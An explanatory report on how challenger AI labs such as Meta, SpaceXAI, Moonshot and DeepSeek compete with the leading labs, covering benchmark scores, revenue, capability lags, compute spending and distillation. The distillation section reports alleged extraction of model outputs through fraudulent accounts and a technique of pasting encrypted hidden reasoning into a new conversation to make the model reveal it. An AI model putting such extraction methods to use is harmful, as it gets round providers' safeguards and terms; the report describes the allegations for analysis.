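# Challenger AI labs: how they compete with the leaders, and how their incentives on safety, disclosure and regulation differ

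## Leading and challenging AI labs, and how their positions are measured

In late 2026 the companies with the most capable AI systems are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (whose lab Google DeepMind makes Gemini). The challengers, which trail them on most measures, include Meta, SpaceXAI (founded by Elon Musk as xAI and merged into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They compete with the leaders for customers, researchers, chips and money. They also decide how much to spend on safety, what to publish and which laws to support, and people disagree about whether being behind makes those decisions better or worse.

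### Basic terms

These companies build and sell models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which software adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions without separate training for each job. Training a model and running the finished model for users, which is called inference, both take compute, meaning chips and the time spent running them. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while others release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify.

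A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and reports that model's tests, risks and safeguards.

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability then available. A leader is a lab at the front on a stated measure, such as capability, revenue or users. A challenger trains its own general-purpose models and trails the leaders on that measure, so a company that builds its product on another company's model is not a challenger. One lab can be a leader on one measure and a challenger on another. Anthropic had the highest public capability score in November 2026, but it was well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025.

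### Capability scores

Test scores are the usual measure of capability, and one closely watched ranking is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The current version, released on 27 October, combines nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train a model on, make up 60% of the score.

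Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it five points above its predecessor, which had scored 57 in October, so its score was about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. Meta's Muse Wonder was well behind these three, with 44 points in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), two fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored in October.

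These places have only recently begun to change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the labs in early September, Google was seventh, below Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Two months later Google was first, until Fable 5.2 passed it. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that one or two labs at a time had led the index for most of the period since late 2022. Four challengers came within ten points of the top only after the start of June.

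Labs' measured positions shift partly because the tests change. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, two points below the best model, and Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed the lab level with OpenAI. Artificial Analysis later rescored the model at 31, on its page *Grok 4.6*. Harder tests lowered everyone's scores, but unevenly. When the October version of the tests replaced the previous one, the gap between the best model overall and the best from an open-weights developer grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis found that gap widest on scientific research tasks and on a hard exam of reasoning and knowledge, so part of the change reflects what the firm chose to test.

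Different indexes can also rank different models first. On the index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, scored 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the order reversed on software tasks, where Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. Challengers also lead on some individual tests. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and a version of Meta's Muse Wonder led one of the knowledge-work tests.

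Price also complicates the comparison. Customers can choose how much computation a model spends on each task. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest. Meta's small model Muse Ember scored 36 in November at $0.14 per task, so Meta offered more capability for the money at that level. But public scores can understate the leaders' capabilities because they leave out unreleased systems. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* noted in August that the frontier labs held back systems too sensitive for the public.

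### Revenue, and the dispute over gross and net

AI companies tend to quote run-rate revenue, which often means one month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this figure far exceeds the money it has taken in. Anthropic's run-rate revenue passed $65 billion in July 2026. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which cites the company's filing with the US securities regulator.

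A second problem in comparing two companies is that they may report revenue differently. Anthropic has been reporting gross revenue, while OpenAI has been reporting net revenue. If a business pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $16, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $84.

This became a public dispute on 8 October 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run-rate for September was close to $50 billion. Earlier reports had put it near $70 billion, and shares in AI companies fell on the news. Accounts differ on where the higher number came from. A Reuters source, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), traced it to an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic. A source told CNBC that the number was $68 billion and included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships,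 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* says investors heard that revenue had grown by 70% and added that growth to August's $40 billion, which also gives $68 billion. Newcomer's *OpenAI Wanted Its Revenue Run-Rate to Match Anthropic’s. Cue the Chaos* blamed OpenAI, Anthropic and the press.

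Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $68 billion a year, gross. Business Standard reported that sales through cloud partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and that the partners kept about 16% of those sales. If those shares still hold, Anthropic's net revenue is about $62 billion a year. OpenAI's figures are about $50 billion net and $70 billion gross, so the two companies are roughly level on gross revenue, and Anthropic leads by about $12 billion on net revenue. Comparing Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net figure would wrongly put the lead at $18 billion.

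Where the challengers' AI revenue can be separated out, it is far smaller than the leaders'. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the combined AI revenue of the six leading Chinese AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined total in October 2026. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) put xAI's revenue run-rate at $3.2 billion in February, but most of that came from the social network X, and sales of access to Grok brought in about $0.5 billion.

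### Users, valuation and compute

OpenAI has the most users, around one billion worldwide according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ranking the others is hard because they count different things. OpenAI publishes weekly users, Google publishes monthly users and Anthropic publishes no consumer figure, according to a comparison by the trade site Everything-PR. Anthropic reports business customers instead. Google's Gemini passed 750 million monthly users by early 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled*, but this is a secondary source and the figure is now most of a year old. Nobody can count every user of an open-weights model, since people run it on their own machines, but in October Newcomer found that models from Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek were the most popular on two cloud services that host such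 models.

Anthropic ranks first by valuation. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and they closed the day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly raised money earlier that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). In February OpenAI was ahead, at $840 billion to Anthropic's $380 billion. Valuations depend on expectations of future profit, which vary widely. In October the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic was worth $150 billion. Labs inside Google and Meta have no valuation of their own, and Rolfes left both companies out of the ranking because search and advertising account for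 so much of their price.

Compute is one measure of a lab's resources, but the best public estimates are a year old. Epoch AI estimated how much each lab was using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Its estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI (with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million) and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million), so either could have been first. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million, yet it took the top capability score within the year. It has also been buying heavily since, with $895.4 billion of spending commitments by the time of its filing, so the order may have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while SpaceX has so much that it rents some out, to Anthropic and Google among others.

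The table puts the eight labs side by side. A dash marks a cell left empty for want of a comparable figure.

| Lab | Intelligence Index score | Revenue | Users or customers | Valuation | Compute in use, Dec 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 2026) | $16.96bn gross, third quarter of 2026 | More than 11,900 customers worth $100,000 or more a year (Sept 2026) | About $2tn (19 Nov 2026) | 1.19m |
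| OpenAI | About 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 2026) | Almost $50bn run-rate, net (Sept 2026) | About 1bn users (Sept 2026) | $1.25tn (Nov 2026) | 1.74m |
| Google | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon, Nov 2026) | Not separable | More than 750m a month (early 2026) | Not separable | 1.58m |
| Meta | 44 (Muse Wonder, Nov 2026) | Not separable | Reported with its other platforms | Not separable | 1.00m |
| SpaceXAI | 31 (Grok 4.6, rescored after Aug 2026) | $3.2bn run-rate including X (Feb 2026) | – | $250bn at the merger (Feb 2026) | 0.62m |
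| Moonshot | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Oct 2026) | – | Among the most used open models on two hosting services (Oct 2026) | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 32 (V4.1 Flash, Oct 2026) | – | Among the most used open models on two hosting services (Oct 2026) | – | – |
| Mistral | No score; Large 4 behind the Chinese open models overall (Oct 2026) | – | – | – | – |
| Sources | PYMNTS, Artificial Analysis, Newcomer | Financial Express, Business Standard, Rolfes | Financial Express, Epoch AI, AlgeriaTech, Everything-PR, Newcomer | The Korea Times, Deutscher, Rolfes | Epoch AI |

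Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led on capability in November 2026, within about five points of one another, and the other five labs were challengers. The gap in points does not directly measure how many months the challengers lagged. Elon Musk, who runs one of the challengers, conceded on 10 November that the next Grok would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would pass it in two or three months. His remarks were quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

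### Three kinds of challenger

Meta's lab and SpaceXAI belong to rich companies that earn their money from other businesses, such as advertising or rockets and satellites, and can pay for years of catching up. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are independent firms with products, and so is Reflection AI, an American company that released an open model in October 2026. These firms have to compete for users now, both with the leaders and with one another. A few research startups have nothing for sale yet. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025 and still had no revenue when Rolfes assessed it in March 2026.

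These groups are likely to behave differently from one another, perhaps as differently as any of them does from the leaders. A lab inside a large company can survive a weak model, but its work has to help the business that pays for it. An investor raised that issue with Axios about both Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A scandal over the lab's chatbot could also lose the parent company customers and goodwill in markets unrelated to AI. An independent firm has less to lose elsewhere and more need to release models, since one that is late or too expensive may find no buyers. A startup without a product has no launch date to meet, no customers to reassure and no public model for outsiders to test, but it depends on its investors' patience. Challengers can also do business with the leaders. SpaceX sells compute to Anthropic, so it earns money from the growth of a company that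 its own lab is trying to overtake.

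## How challengers close the capability gap

A capability lag is the number of months a challenger takes to reach a level of capability after a leader does. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, between four and eight months behind. One index put Moonshot's Kimi K3 less than two months behind when the model came out in July. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills and convert scores into time differently.

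### Turning scores into months

No single test suits every model, because old models fail nearly all of a hard test and new ones get nearly everything right on an easy one. Researchers therefore start by putting all the models on one scale, often with item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates a model's chance of solving a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success,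 so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

The next step is to find when a leader first reached the challenger's score. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and the model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level on 5 February, with 155.3, so Muse Spark was about two months behind. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the two-month gap is approximate.

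Another way to estimate the lag in months is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's monthly gain. A gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index is 4 months if the frontier gains 2 points a month, but 6.4 months if it gains 1.25. Both rates are realistic. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trends of 25 points a year for Anthropic and 14.3 for OpenAI, or about 2.1 and 1.2 points a month. OpenAI's gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was slower, at 8.2 points in eight and a half months, or about 1 point a month.

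These lags all measure how long ago the leaders reached the challenger's current level. The time a challenger will need to match today's best model has to be forecast, and it can be much longer. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the first measure, but projected in the same analysis that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April.

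### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights are private, for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open-weight models trailed by 8 points and four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a three-month lag for the period since January 2023.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI refitted its index many times on random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

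CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a longer lag of about eight months. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private (44% against 60%), and on the partly private version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%). CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

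Epoch AI noted that its estimate of the lag may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for public tests. A customer's own work is more like a private test than a public one, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to practical use.

Opinions differed most over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leaders' newest models, in the evaluator Arena's comparison of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable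 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count, and K3 was strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess. The claim that China had caught up was true of some kinds of programming but did not hold across the board.

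Security researchers have measured the lag in cyber capabilities separately because it is how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was four months on narrow tasks that test one skill at a time and seven on simulated attacks on whole networks, which a model must plan and carry out in many steps. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate, of 5.7 months.

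AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the frontier but did not give the lag in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in about 20.

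In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability. Two weeks earlier, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Anthropic had warned that the model rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic had first announced Mythos in April and a rival could match it but still be months behind.

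### Lags for Meta and SpaceXAI

Open-weight models are only a proxy for challengers' models, because OpenAI and Google have also released open models, and some challengers' models, such as Muse Spark and Grok 4, were closed. Muse Spark lagged by two months in April 2026, less than Epoch AI's average for open models. Grok 4 had almost no lag when it came out in July 2025. It scored 147.4 on the index, while OpenAI's o3, one of the best models then available, scored 147.3. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

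A lab's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until it releases a better one. If Muse Spark was still Meta's best model when Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, Meta's lag had grown from two months to more than five. On a preliminary and unofficial score, thezvi placed K3 ahead of every model from Meta, SpaceX and even Google.

By November 2026 both companies were behind Moonshot on the Artificial Analysis index, so their lags were probably at least as long as Moonshot's. Their early results don't reflect their positions at that point.

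| Source | Date | Models and skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
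| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Worked out from Epoch AI's scores | April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark, general index | About 2 months |
| Worked out from Epoch AI's scores | July 2025 | SpaceXAI's Grok 4, general index | Almost none |

### Published methods and hired researchers

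A lag of several months is short for companies with so few resources. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Challengers stay only several months behind partly because they do not have to discover everything themselves.

Challengers learn some of the leaders' methods from papers and technical reports. Even when a developer publishes little, rivals can learn from its product what is possible. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. In biology, a small academic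 team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

Copying still takes time. If a challenger understood a new method perfectly on the day a leader released it, but needed three months for the training run, the leader would have three more months to improve. In practice the challenger also has to work out which details matter, and MiniMax and Z.AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The leaders can copy too, most easily from labs that release their weights and describe their designs.

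Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge from their old lab, including what failed, which labs seldom publish. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, for example. But researchers also leave challengers for the leaders, which can usually pay more. Epoch AI put junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring helps a challenger most when it has a parent company rich enough to outbid the leaders, which few independent labs can do.

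### Falling costs and efficient design

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time as researchers find better training methods and prepare better data, so later challengers pay less to reach it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, one-eleventh as many. However, the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and the comparison leaves out the cost of experiments.

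Finished models also get cheaper to run. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. These figures use list prices, so they reflect profit margins as well as efficiency. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found a much smaller price advantage. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

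Scarce chips give challengers a strong reason to economise. DeepSeek developed a way to compress what a model keeps in memory about the text it has already read. It also developed a training method that compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second large model to judge them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a design called a mixture of experts. Its 2.8 trillion parameters are divided into groups called experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each word or part of a word. This lets it store the knowledge of a very large model while computing with only about 50 billion parameters at a time. Moonshot said design changes and better training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability.

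Epoch AI doubted that this kind of ingenuity could overcome a tenfold shortage of compute. Small labs may take design risks that a leader with an expensive training run would avoid. But testing a new design also takes compute, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer behind nearly all current language models, bring larger gains in larger models. Labs with plenty of compute developed most of the major advances. K3's progress may owe more to its size than to its design. It was by far the largest open-weight model at its release, and thezvi judged its score to be about what one would expect from a Kimi model that big. Moonshot cannot soon repeat such a large increase in size.

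### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then trains the weaker model (the student) to produce similar answers. In a second method, the student writes the answers, the teacher grades them, and the developer uses the grades to train the student.

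Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In the original form of the technique, the smaller model learns from the probabilities that the larger one assigns to every possible next word. An outsider who buys access to a closed model usually sees only the words it produces, which carry less information, but a model trained on them can still learn a great deal.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's small Qwen models by training them on R1's outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so a model can be too small to acquire the larger model's abilities. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capability several-fold. The savings are larger for a narrow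 skill. But a distilled model may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, it also needs reinforcement learning, in which it improves through trial and error.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude's outputs to train rival models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of getting round both restrictions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often with the help of resellers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting outputs, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic said it identified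 the labs from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic later accused Alibaba too, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek the same month, in a memo to a US House committee. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on it.

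The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that K3 was distilled (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*).

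On 30 September OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Companies often show users only a summary of this reasoning, partly because the full text would be useful for training rival models. In one technique, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* says OpenAI linked a core group of accounts to Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved was working together.

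### How much distillation could explain

Most of the extraction that OpenAI described came too late to help train Kimi K3, though it could have helped a successor. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, but Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so its outputs could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic's February allegations fit K3's timeline better because they describe millions of exchanges months before the model's release.

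The volume of data also differs greatly between labs. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from its 13 million exchanges. If the other labs' exchanges were equally long, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. Developers have distilled R1 using about 4 billion tokens. On these figures, distillation could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot considerably, but the traffic Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek was too small to explain much of its progress. DeepSeek may also have used other models, as OpenAI alleges.

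K3's weakness in cyber tasks is another clue that it may have been trained on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 refuses many requests about hacking, so those answers would include few good examples. One commenter whom thezvi quotes suggested this explanation but thought it more likely that open models simply reason less well.

The companies accusing Chinese labs of distillation compete with them and hold most of the evidence, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. But Anthropic's account of how it traced the traffic is detailed, and Chinese labs have probably done some distillation. Distillation probably explains part of their catching up, but much less than all of it. thezvi reached the same view of K3, and Epoch AI concluded that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but not eliminate it.

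### What reopens the gap

A challenger has to improve as fast as the leaders just to keep its lag constant. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods, each with its own tests. In each period, a leader pulled ahead with a new kind of model, and the others then worked out how to copy it. Open models took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the current period, which began with models that can do long tasks as agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2. The trend towards faster copying rests on only three periods and on tests that the researchers chose themselves. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on some versions of such tests, including the researchers' own, but the researchers still preferred Fable for daily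 work.

More compute for experiments helps the leaders start these bursts. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI, so a lab with ten times as much can try more ideas and check more of them at full scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected American companies' new data centres and export controls on chips for China to widen the compute gap in the near term. Tang Jie, who leads Z.AI, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might in fact be growing.

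The true gap can be wider than the measured one, because public tests date a capability from a model's release and the leader may have had it for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before Fable 5 reached the public. A challenger that matched Mythos in March 2027, as scaling01 projected, would be 11 months behind the announcement but more than 12 months behind Anthropic's own use of the model. Challengers hold unreleased models too, but scaling01 argued that American labs test theirs for safety more thoroughly, which might add a month to the true gap.

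Leaders can also prevent distillation by not releasing a model to the public, because rivals cannot train on outputs they never see. This would slow challengers, but the leader would lose sales unless it offered the model to selected customers.

AI systems that do AI research could widen the gap even if every lab's share of compute stayed the same. A leader can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has access to it, and so build the next one sooner. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Challengers can also use their own models for research. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, and faster code reduces the computing time each experiment takes, which helps a lab with few chips. But if a better research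 model speeds up the next round of progress, the lab with the best one gains the most, and a five-month lag becomes a larger difference in capability.

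## How challengers pay for compute and researchers

A lab has to pay for most of a frontier model before it can sell access to it. Training is a fixed cost, the same whether the model attracts a thousand users or a billion. Leaders can now cover much of that cost from sales. Most challengers have too few customers to do so, so they depend on a parent company, investors, suppliers or a government, and these backers want different things in return.

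### Where the money goes

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, are the best recent evidence of a leader's costs. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that $2.38 billion of this went on serving customers and up to $640 million on free use of Claude, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

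Even the compute for serving users is partly a fixed cost. Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). A lab that overestimates demand may still have to pay for chips it doesn't need.

The training run that produces a released model is a small part of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese developers, over slightly later periods, were 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.AI. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

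Copying the leaders' methods should reduce a follower's need for experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but it falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and Z.AI's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three labs and wide margins of error, it is hard to say how much copying reduces the need for experiments.

Epoch AI has broken down the whole budgets of three labs:

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (Jan–Sept 2025) | Z.AI (Jan–June 2025) |
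|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $53m | $27m |
| Total spending | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The figures in the Anthropic column come from press reports. The company's prospectus later gave higher totals for 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). It put operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. By those figures, Anthropic spent about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue, compared with almost $6 for MiniMax and more than $11 for Z.AI.

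Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). By then its customers were paying for its research, whereas investors paid for nearly all of the research at MiniMax and Z.AI in 2025.

### What $1 billion buys

Several challengers have raised about $1 billion at a time. In mid-October 2026, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the transaction price, $1 billion would rent about 41,700 H100s for a year, compared with about 32,300 at the advertised price.

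OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, could supply those 365 million chip-hours in less than nine days. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so $1 billion would cover about a week.

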